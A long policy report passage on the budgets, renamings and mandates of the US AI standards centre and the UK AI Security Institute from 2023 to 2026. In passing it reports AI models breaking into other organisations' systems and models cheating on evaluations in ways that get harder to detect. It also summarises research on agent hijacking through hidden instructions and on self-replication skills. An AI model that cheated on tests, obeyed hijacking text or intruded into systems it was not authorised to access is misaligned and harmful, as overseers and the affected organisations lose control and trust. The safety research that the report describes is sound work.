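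The table below shows what each possible ending would mean for an imaginary body that received $10 million last year and expects $20 million this year.

| How the round ends | Money for the year | Effect on the body |
|---|---|---|
| Full-year bill by 11 December, with the increase | $20m | It has spent about $2m and has nearly ten months to use the other $18m |
| Stopgap to 31 March, then a bill with the increase | $20m | It has spent about $5m and has six months to use the other $15m |
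| Stopgap for the whole year | $10m | It gets no increase |
| No law by 11 December | Nothing new until Congress acts | It halts most work unless it has money left from another source |

If the increase arrived in April, the body would have to spend three times as fast in the second half of the year as in the first. It could not hire specialists that quickly, so it would probably spend more on contracts and computing than planned. If it left the money unspent, a sceptical legislator could argue that it had not needed the increase. The money might not be available in April, since agencies can wait for access to funds after a bill becomes law, according to Mondaq (2026).

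A delay can also affect the following year. Agencies were already preparing their 2028 requests in September 2026, according to Mondaq, and the president's request is due on 1 February 2027. With a stopgap to the end of March, officials would have to finish the 2028 request without knowing the 2027 figure. They might then base the body's request on the old, low figure of $10 million.

In late November, the White House sent Congress its list of anomalies, or exceptions to the next stopgap funding bill. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) names items including $2 billion for NASA's Artemis moon programme, $5 billion for missile defence and more than $20 billion for submarines, but none for an AI safety body. A few million dollars would hardly affect the total, but a small body has to persuade its department and the White House budget office to include its request.

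A body's shutdown risk also depends on which of the twelve bills funds it. According to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026), a funding lapse closed parts of the Department of Homeland Security from 14 February to 30 April 2026, the longest such lapse on record for a federal department. That department includes CISA. NIST, which hosts the US centre, already had its money for the year because it is funded by a different bill, which Congress had settled in January.

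### Preparing for a surge and using it well

The political scientist John Kingdon argued that major policy changes happen when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics come together, which opens a "window" for reform. An election or a shift in public opinion can make the politics favourable, according to the textbook chapter *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity*. An AI safety body can have a proposal ready for such a shift, though it cannot control when one happens.

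The proposal should include costs, since the lack of a reliable figure was one reason Obernolte gave for withdrawing his amendment on the US centre. A body could work out what it would do with $20 million, $50 million or $100 million a year, including how many models it could test and how many people it would have to hire. It should finish this work early, because a body that wanted a place in the 2028 request needed its figures by about the summer of 2026, more than a year before the money would arrive.

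A smaller permanent increase is often better for a safety body than a large one-off sum, though politicians may prefer to announce the one-off sum when public attention surges. Suppose a body can choose between $30 million spread over three years and an extra $5 million every year. After six years the totals are equal, and after that the permanent increase is worth more. It also raises the base for later budgets. Congress or a minister could still reverse it, but only by making a visible cut, whereas a one-off sum ends automatically.

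A founder who cannot get a permanent increase can still improve the terms on which the money is given. In the US, the most useful changes would be a minimum sum in the appropriations act itself and permission to spend the money over more than one year. With that permission, a body that got its increase in April would have time to recruit good staff. If a stopgap funding bill looked likely, the body's supporters should ask for an exception before the White House sends Congress its list of requested exceptions.

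A body that promises to "make AI safe" while the public is enthusiastic will disappoint people when they realise how difficult that is. A safer promise would be one within the body's control, such as testing at least ten frontier models a year and reporting the results within a set time. Legislators can check such a promise, and a body that keeps it has a good answer when they ask what the last budget increase achieved.

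After public attention fades, the body needs supporters who still have a practical use for its work, such as government departments that rely on its tests or researchers who use its tools. The companies it tests can also be useful allies, but a body with no other supporters would be in the position Bernstein described.

A safety body should also prepare for a reorganisation, since replacement has been much more common than closure. Good records of its test methods and past results would help a successor continue the work, especially if experienced staff leave during the change. It should also update its costed plan every year, because a scandal or serious incident could restore its funding at short notice, as happened to some older inspection agencies.

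## The United States centre, 2023 to 2026

Congress set aside up to $10 million for the US centre in each of its first three budget years. Although that limit stayed the same, between 2023 and the autumn of 2026 the government renamed the centre twice, the White House removed a new director after four days, and the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of AI models.

### The institute under President Biden

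President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 focused on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy development" of AI, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). Days later, the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute. Its mandate was to develop standards for model safety, security and testing, along with ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and to provide test environments for researchers studying new risks and known harms. Elizabeth Kelly, who had advised Biden on economic policy, became its first director in February 2024 and left a year later.

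The institute tested models under voluntary agreements, signing the first with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Slides that NIST (2026) prepared for its outside advisers describe the terms. A developer gives the centre access to a model before and after release, and waives its terms of service so that testers can try to break the model's safeguards. The centre shares its results with the developer in confidence. That confidentiality may be why the only reports on particular models named in the slides are about DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

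NIST also created a consortium to involve companies and universities in the work. It launched in 2024 with about 200 members and grew to about 280, but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found no public record of its meetings or achievements.

The institute published more of its own work. In January 2025 it released experiments on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email. For these, staff built a copy of an office software suite and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. Near the end of Biden's term, the institute also released draft guidelines on managing AI risks, including the use of AI to make biological weapons, according to *US removes 'safety' from AI Safety Institute*.

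The Republican Party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The institute stayed open because the commerce secretary had established it through a separate decision.

### The 2025 renaming and the AI Action Plan

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he said that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The institute, however, had no power to limit anyone. Lutnick kept its voluntary agreements and left it inside NIST.

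The White House's AI Action Plan followed on 23 July. It recommended more than 90 federal actions and named NIST directly in over 25 of them. Some of these matched what the centre already did, such as developing the science of evaluation and testing models for risks to national security. Others were new, or gave existing work a different purpose:

- testing Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points
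- helping to write security standards for AI data centres
- publishing guidelines so that federal agencies can evaluate AI systems themselves
- bringing industries together to speed up the adoption of AI and measure its effect on productivity.

The plan also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST still listed this revision as future work in March 2026.

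By then the centre had five focus areas, although its appropriation had not grown. It wanted to help AI spread through the US economy, encourage other countries to adopt American AI, track competition with China, support secure deployment, and protect American AI from adversaries. It also led a taskforce on national security testing, whose members included the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War.

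### Directors, agreements and the end of published assessments

In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher who had just become the centre's head. At about the same time, Lutnick invited White House science policy director Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross to help manage the centre, according to a report by The Information that CNA relayed in October.

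His successor, Chris Fall, received a briefing on the technical capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model and held technical meetings with the company and administration officials during the dispute over it, according to Transformer. Fall resigned in July after only a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Arvind Raman, a mechanical engineer whom the Senate confirmed as head of NIST on 18 May, therefore runs both the centre and an agency with more than 2,500 staff.

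Yet the centre's testing programme was expanding. When NIST announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, it said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the White House's earlier emphasis on innovation without guardrails. Reports the day before had suggested that the administration might require new models to be cleared before release.

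On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. Later that month, despite the administration's renewed interest in testing, officials told the centre to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Gizmodo described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

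Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected to the halt in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios dated 26 June. *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) connects the halt with Trump's order, which gave instructions to the Treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA. Budd wanted the centre to be able to publish again, arguing that its research helps American developers of models and benchmarks compete (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). His position suggests that support for publication doesn't depend on sharing the Biden administration's view of AI risk.

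The pause continued past 1 August, one of the order's main deadlines, when officials had to complete a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. They finished on time, but the White House would not say whether it would publish the framework either, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. In November, the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

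The halt may not have applied to reports on foreign models. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, though the centre might have posted it just before the order to stop took effect. If officials did exempt these reports, the public could read about the weaknesses of Chinese systems but not about those of the American systems that far more Americans use.

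The administration had recently asked Congress to pay for more of these reports. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, published in April, requested $5 million for researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models. The agency promised to publish eight testing reports in 2027 if Congress approved the whole increase for the centre and four if it did not, rising to 12 and five by 2029. Congress can easily use these targets to check whether publication has resumed.

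### The autumn renaming and the White House

In September 2026, Trump ordered the federal government to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) uses internal documents and meeting recordings to describe how NASA's leaders pressed staff to change the agency's communications and digital systems quickly. NIST's main web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by 30 September. Because the order covered the whole government, the centre's new name is not evidence of a new purpose, unlike the 2025 name.

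In October, the White House planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A month later, two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is still formally part of NIST.

An informal arrangement is hard for outsiders to monitor. NIST notified the congressional committees that control its budget when it wanted to reorganise its semiconductor offices in April, but asking staff to report to someone else leaves no such record. The centre also has no box of its own on the current or proposed organisation chart in NIST's budget submission, so even a formal move might not show up there.

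Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise the centre's work and that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, said the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that called for secrecy. He thought this approach overshadowed risks to privacy, consumers and civil rights.

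The events of 2026 give some support to these fears. If The Information's account is right, Kratsios and Cairncross were already helping to manage the centre when it received the order to stop publishing. But it is hard to blame the new reporting line for all of the centre's lost independence, because the White House had removed Burns while the centre still answered to the Commerce Department.

The opposite view is that the centre was too far from the decisions that mattered. According to Transformer, the centre's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the government's decision to block Mythos. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer. Others told the Associated Press that the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

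Some evidence supports the hope of more money. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. He said that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wanted to recruit them for limited "tours of duty". However, the administration had already requested the centre's large budget increase in April, before the October plan, and Congress had not approved it by 5 December.

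The centre's influence may also depend on officials who no longer coordinate AI policy. In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force that reports directly to him and his chief of staff. The leaders named in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. They do not include Kratsios, Cairncross or anyone from the centre.

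The companies' safety pact with Trump adds to the uncertainty because it relies on independent auditors. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role government testing would have if companies were also evaluating themselves and hiring outsiders to evaluate them.

So far, the case that the centre has lost independence is stronger, because publication has stopped and the extra money has not arrived. The move to the White House would look much better if the centre started publishing unfavourable results about American models again, or if a government decision on a model visibly followed its tests.

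### What changed in the mandate

The table compares the centre's tasks under its three names. The first column combines the 2023 announcement with what the institute did under Biden. The second uses the six-point list that the Commerce Department issued in 2025, and the third uses the six-point list on NIST's website in autumn 2026.

| Subject | US AI Safety Institute | CAISI, June 2025 | CAISSI, autumn 2026 |
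|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Safe and trustworthy AI | "Harnessing and securing the potential" of commercial AI | Same, with "SI" in place of "AI" |
| Tests of American models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Kept, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons | Same |
| Tests of rivals' models | Not among the announced tasks | Added, covering capabilities, backdoors and foreign influence | Same |
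| Standards | Safety, security and testing | Security guidelines and voluntary standards, with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory | Same, but with "NIST staff" |
| AI-generated content | Ways to authenticate it | Dropped | Still absent |
| Outside researchers | Test environments for studying new risks and known harms | Dropped, though research with industry continues | Still absent |
| Work abroad | Shared best practices for reducing risk | Opposition to "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation, and US dominance of standards | Same |

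Almost all of the changes came in 2025. The 2026 list uses the new term for AI and no longer names the Information Technology Laboratory, which does much of NIST's other work on AI, but is otherwise the same as the 2025 list. Comparing only these two lists would not show that the centre lost its permanent director and got a new reporting line.

Neither list includes a duty to publish, so the administration could stop the centre's reports without changing its mandate. The AI Action Plan asked NIST to publish evaluations of Chinese models, but only "as appropriate".

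The centre has less responsibility for the AI Safety Institute's original subjects, but some of the work missing from its list continues elsewhere in NIST. The Information Technology Laboratory runs evaluations of deepfakes and a programme on the risks and impacts of AI systems in use. The consortium dropped "Safety" from its name in May 2026 and set innovation and adoption as goals, but its six new task groups include one on risks and impacts and another on bias and the limitations of generative AI.

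### From safety to standards and security

Observers disagreed about how much the 2025 renaming meant. MacKenzie wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), that the core mission would continue under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift away from reducing long-term risks and holding developers accountable, and towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

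MacKenzie's view fits the testing record well. The centre kept its agreements with developers and continued to study cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also developed its earlier work on agent hijacking into an automated system that searches for attacks and measures how much effort it takes to exploit each model. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, was still its head of AI safety in July 2026.

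Carvao's view better explains what the centre does with its results and which questions it has added. A body concerned only with safety would have little reason to oppose foreign regulation or promote the adoption of American products. It also wouldn't need to test whether a Chinese model repeats government propaganda, though a security agency might. In its 2027 budget request, NIST paired funding for publishing evaluations with the aim of promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values".

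The phrase "demonstrable risks" could have narrowed the testing too. In 2025 a director might have used it to exclude loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it, because there were few real examples. By the summer of 2026 that argument was much weaker. OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems, and Representative Jay Obernolte told Kratsios at the July hearing that this underscored the urgency of the centre's mission. The centre has also published research on how AI agents cheat in evaluations, which many safety researchers would consider part of their field.

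The two views are therefore largely compatible. The technical staff seem to have kept doing similar tests, while the administration changed why they were done and who the results were for. Companies that want help finding flaws before a release may notice little difference, but members of the public who want to know whether a model is safe have lost more.

### Which budget figure is which

Reports on the centre's budget use at least five different amounts, and most of them are correct for some purpose.

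| Amount | What it covers | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's yearly allocation for the centre, fiscal 2024 to 2026 | To judge whether Congress's support has changed |
| $11 million | NIST's baseline for the centre in its 2027 request | To measure the increase the administration wanted |
| About $15 million | The 2026 allocation plus half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund | To estimate what the centre could spend in 2026 |
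| $27 million or $28 million | The centre's total under the 2027 request | To see what the administration proposed |
| $55 million or $56 million | All of NIST's AI work in 2026, including the centre | To judge NIST's AI programme as a whole |

NIST's baseline is $1 million higher than the allocation, perhaps because it includes some of NIST's general AI money or overheads. On either figure, the centre receives only about a fifth of NIST's AI budget. ARI and 25 other organisations kept the two amounts separate in an April letter to House appropriators (ARI, 2026).

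The two totals for 2027 differ because they treat inflation differently. The budget submission adds a programme increase of $16.05 million to the $11 million baseline, for a total of about $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), published two months later, gives an increase of $17 million and a total of $28 million. Its increase matches the rise in NIST's whole AI budget from $56 million to $73 million, which includes $947,000 for inflation across all the agency's AI work. The lower total is therefore the better figure for the centre.

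NIST proposed to spend $11 million of the increase on rapid testing and $5 million on research and publishing. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for the July hearing, calls the testing money "a base of $11 million", but the centre's existing baseline is a separate $11 million.

The request would pay for 34 new posts, including AI researchers, evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive cyber operations. NIST expected to fill them gradually, so it budgeted for only 25 full-time equivalents in the first year. Pay and benefits would take about $5.1 million, or 32% of the increase. Most of the rest would go on contracts, services and equipment.

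The highest salary in the plan is $169,279, which supports Kratsios's point about recruitment. In March, NIST had asked its advisers how it could hire talented AI researchers faster. If the centre couldn't fill these posts at the planned salaries, a larger appropriation would add less capacity than the budget suggests.

### A bigger centre inside a smaller NIST

The administration wanted to expand the centre while cutting NIST's other laboratory work. Its budget request would reduce total funding for NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, a cut of 14%. Because AI funding would rise by $17 million, other laboratory work would lose about $132 million, or 17%.

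Quantum science and biotechnology would each lose about a third of their funding. Fundamental and applied metrology, the science of measurement on which much of NIST's reputation rests, would lose 19%. The plan keeps all 886 metrology posts, so NIST would have to cut contracts, grants and equipment or leave posts empty.

This could hurt the centre, which depends on the rest of NIST for standards work and shared services. The budget for cybersecurity and privacy, one of the fields closest to the centre's own, would fall by $3 million. But nearly all of the centre's new money would go to evaluations, which measurement laboratories cannot easily do, so a minister with a fixed budget might reasonably prefer to fund the centre. The request still shows why a founder should check the host agency's budget as well as the new body's.

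Congress had resisted a similar plan the year before. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS conference bill summary* highlighted that the bill rejected a $150 million cut to NIST's research and gave the agency $1.847 billion. But $663 million of that was for one-off projects chosen by members of Congress. According to Gates and Szakal's figures, NIST's budget without those projects rose by only 2% from 2025, and funding for its laboratory programmes fell by nearly 2%.

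The House bill for 2027, H.R. 8845, which the House Appropriations Committee (2026) reported on 15 May, gives the laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the president requested. According to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies summary*, this is $119 million below the 2026 level. The bill keeps a $175 million manufacturing programme that the administration wanted to end.

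That total does not show how much the centre would receive. If NIST's AI work received the full $73 million under the House bill, the other laboratory programmes would have to shrink by 17%. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* promises support for AI research at NIST and two other science agencies, alongside quantum science and weather research. This promise is general enough to be kept without any increase for the centre.

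Readers can compare the amounts for the centre under NIST's research account in the House committee's report (119-652) and the Senate's explanatory statement. The wording also matters, because another "up to" figure would not guarantee the centre any money. Until Congress agrees on a final version, the stopgap law keeps NIST mostly at its 2026 funding level, and the centre has no new appropriation for its 34 proposed posts.

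## The United Kingdom institute, 2023 to 2026

In October 2026, British ministers promised the UK institute an extra £120 million, while the US centre was waiting for Congress to decide on its own increase. A month later, the prime minister published the institute's warning that AI could outpace human control. But the institute still has no legal powers, and that autumn it went 17 days without access to new American models.

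### From taskforce to institute

Safety was only one purpose of the £100 million taskforce that ministers announced in April 2023. They modelled it on the taskforce that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, and its leaders were to report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The government planned to spend the money on infrastructure and public procurement, and expected the first pilots in public services within six months.

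Ministers renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September, according to a statement to UK Parliament. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that only the safety research and testing passed to the new institute in November. In just over six months, ministers had changed the body's name twice and removed its work on public-sector AI and national capability without legislation.

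The UK government's founding paper gave the institute four priorities for its tests:

- capabilities that people could misuse, for example to carry out cyberattacks or acquire weapons
- effects on society, including bias, discrimination, loss of privacy, manipulation and harm to democracy
- the security of AI systems, including how easily users can get round their safeguards
- loss of control, for example if an AI system deceives its operators or copies itself.

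The institute's job covered both AI safety and AI security. Ministers defined AI safety broadly, as understanding, preventing and reducing deliberate or accidental harm from AI, and AI security more narrowly, as protecting AI systems from attackers. Under these definitions, a chatbot that helped a terrorist would be a safety problem, while the theft of its underlying model would be a security problem.

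The testing depended on developers' voluntary cooperation from the start. Leading developers had pledged to give the taskforce priority access to their models, and ministers could say only that they would seek the same access for the institute.

### The February 2025 renaming

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the body the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. By "security" he meant national security and crime, so the new name covered much of what ministers had called "safety" in 2023. In the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said the institute's work "won't change". The same announcement ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech and added a criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office, to study crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

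| Subject | Remit in November 2023 | Remit after February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | One of several priorities | The main focus |
| Crime | Cybercrime, as a form of misuse | A new team with the Home Office, covering a wider range of crimes |
| Bias and discrimination | Named as a subject for tests and research | Dropped |
| Freedom of speech | Not named | Excluded |
| Manipulation and harm to democracy | Named as a subject for tests | No specific task |
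| Loss of control | One of four testing priorities | Kept, mainly as a future risk |
| Models to test | The most advanced, including open-source ones | Models from any country, open or closed |
| Power over developers | None | None |

Ministers had never listed freedom of speech among the institute's subjects, so excluding it changed little. The closest subjects in the founding paper were disinformation and the "filter bubbles" that personalised assistants might create. Removing bias did narrow the institute's mandate, because the paper had named it several times.

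The institute kept its basic mission. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, a 2025 contract notice that used the new name, still described the mission as minimising surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid advances in AI.

### The case for a tighter focus, and what critics feared

Kyle (2025) defended the change in a letter to the Commons science committee. He argued that AI capabilities relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months, and that the new focus matched what the public expected of such a body. He wrote that his department would deal with bias in other ways, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of tools against discrimination.

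He also told MPs, in a statement repeated in the Lords (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025), that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always" had. This may fairly describe how staff spent their time, but it does not fit their original mandate. When the UK government launched the institute in 2023, it promised to explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI.

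In the founding paper, ministers had given a better argument for specialising, although they were not using it to exclude bias. Some national security tests require highly sensitive knowledge, so only governments can run them. Universities and charities can study bias without it, so a small public body might do more good by leaving that subject to them.

However, outsiders usually can't test a model until it is released. If the institute doesn't look for bias in unreleased models, only people working for the developer may be able to. A programme that funds tools against discrimination would not fill this gap unless it too had early access.

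Critics worried that no one would now be clearly responsible for some harms from AI. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to address these harms. He mentioned scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that neglecting such problems could turn the public against the technology. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, feared that the government would leave decisions about training data to the largest internet platforms.

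The Independent also noted that the UK had joined the United States that week in refusing to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris. The government said it objected because the declaration lacked practical clarity and avoided harder questions about national security, so the timing is only weak evidence that the new name was a gesture to Washington.

### Whether the research narrowed

The institute's publications since then suggest that its research narrowed much less than its name. In December 2025 it released its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of trends across its tests. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the subjects included political persuasion and models' ability to act on their own, as well as biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. In tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself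 across the internet, success rates had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years, although the institute thought models would probably fail in real conditions.

That report is imperfect evidence of what happened after the renaming, because it drew on two years of testing and more than half of that period came before February 2025. The institute's work in 2026 is a better guide:

- In February, it announced a partnership with the voice company ElevenLabs to study the "security and societal implications" of AI voices.
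- In May, its researchers published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee.
- In June, its "Human Influence" researchers released a benchmark that measures whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask, in five languages.

The institute has also studied how models "cheat" by pursuing a task in ways that the task's rules forbid. Its researchers found that cheating may become harder to detect as models improve, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The institute runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside research on making AI systems behave as intended. By February 2026 the project had £27 million from the institute and its partners and was supporting 60 research projects.

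So the institute continued to study manipulation and loss of control, which a narrow reading of "security" might have excluded. None of these examples concerns bias, which is consistent with the 2025 announcement. Publications don't show how many staff work on each subject. The institute may also keep some of its national security work secret, which would make it look less focused on security than it is.

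### From a flat budget to an extra £120 million

The 2025 spending review gave the institute the long-term funding that ministers had promised in 2023, but kept its planned budget flat. Its reputation was still growing. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described the institute as a blueprint for other governments and noted that the Trump administration was considering rules somewhat similar to its approach.

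Then a series of incidents made AI security much more prominent.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models; Anthropic then finds similar break-ins by its own models |
| September | News emerges that an OpenAI model hacked an Australian government health website |
| 22 October | Governments and companies shut down websites after AI models find critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language |
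| 24 October | Ministers announce the extra £120 million |
| 28 October | The chancellor presents the Budget |
| Late November | Attackers, probably using AI tools, force services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline |
| 29 November | The institute's directors write to the prime minister |
| 30 November | The prime minister responds in public |

The institute's letter cannot have caused the increase, because its directors wrote it 36 days after ministers announced the money. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions also came too late to have caused it. The PHP emergency came two days before the announcement and probably affected the publicity more than the amount, since the Treasury normally settles Budget measures earlier than that.

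The incidents from July to September could have influenced the decision. Ministers had planned a flat budget a year earlier. They presented the added money as protection against cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

But there were other reasons to expect an increase at some point. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in Cabinet. Before the Budget, the trade association techUK had asked for more funding for the institute. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute's tests of unreleased models with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities and notes that it has recruited top technical staff despite paying less than companies do.

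Public alarm probably sped up the increase and made it larger, while the institute's record probably helped determine who received the money. Without the incidents, ministers could have waited for the next spending review. If they make the higher budget permanent in that review, when public attention may have moved on, it will be easier to argue that they would have increased it anyway.

### The new units beside the institute

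Ministers gave most of the new AI security money to other bodies. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) puts the total for AI security at more than £415 million. The institute's £120 million is at most 29% of that. The prime minister's office later gave a figure of £500 million, which also included protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

| New body or programme | Money | Job | Likely relation to the institute |
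|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m, including £100m for a laboratory | Use AI to detect and track biological threats | Mostly adds to its work |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents | Adds a response role, but shares its interest in how agents behave |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | Help Britain understand and reduce its weaknesses to cyberattack | Adds to its work |
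| National Cyber Shield, first phase | £60m | Develop AI agents for cyber defence | Adds to its work |

None of these jobs replaces the institute's main task of testing frontier models. The biosecurity laboratory's work is related to one part of that task, because the institute tests whether AI can help people do dangerous biology. However, tracking outbreaks or other biological threats requires different methods from testing a chatbot. The laboratory and the institute could usefully exchange findings.

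OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in model credits and access, according to techUK. This could be worth more than its public funding. If the companies withdrew their support, the laboratory would lose many of its tools even if its public budget stayed the same.

The National Agentic Security Unit could overlap most with the institute. On 12 October, Narayan said that the institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and the digital department would work together on ways to contain incidents involving AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Just over two weeks later, the Budget funded this separate unit to investigate and respond to such incidents. Professional Security (2026) gives the unit's budget and purpose but not who will run it or how it will share work with the institute.

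In 2025, ministers put the criminal misuse team inside the institute. With a separate unit for agents, an emergency would not pull the institute's testers away from their research, but both bodies will want to hire the same few specialists. The unit's investigators will also learn how agents escape in practice, and the institute needs that information to design better tests. An agreement to share evidence from every incident would matter more than which department hosts the unit.

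### The letter of 29 November and the new tasks

The letter from de Zoete and Burnikell, the institute's directors, gave a much starker warning than ministers had when they renamed the institute. The directors told Burnham that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months". They wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their conclusion that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, although they remained "highly uncertain".

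The warning was based partly on the institute's measurements of how quickly models were improving at long cyber tasks. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* adds that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. These figures support the claim that capabilities are growing fast. They are weaker evidence about whether anyone will lose control of an AI system, since people using AI as a tool could have carried out most of the reported attacks.

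On 30 November, Burnham presented the warning to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The compact's principles would include human control over AI, prompt reporting of incidents and independent checks on developers.

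He also gave the institute its extra tasks of working on international standards for discussion, helping other countries and doing evaluations for companies, according to 10 Downing Street.

These tasks partly continued earlier work. Some of the October money was already for work on standards. In May the institute had agreed to collaborate with its Australian counterpart, and in June Britain had issued a joint statement on AI safety with Germany. Several other national institutes use the institute's testing software, Inspect, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The main change is that officials who had mostly produced evidence will now help to draft rules for governments to negotiate. Ministers had said in 2023 that the institute would not determine government regulation, and standards "for discussion" stay just within that limit.

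The letter also shows the strength and weakness of the institute's position in government. Its directors could give the prime minister alarming advice and see it published a day later, while the US centre was not allowed to publish its assessments. But Burnham chose to publish this letter, and no statute would oblige him to publish advice he found inconvenient. The letter supported a campaign he had already begun. He had pressed the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the risks on 28 November, the day before the letter was dated.

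### Working without legal powers

The institute's dependence on goodwill became a practical problem in September 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. By 12 October it was testing frontier models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

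That month the Financial Times also reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. A government spokesperson replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The spokesperson called the institute the best-funded body of its kind in the world, but its budget and expertise did not give it a right to see the models.

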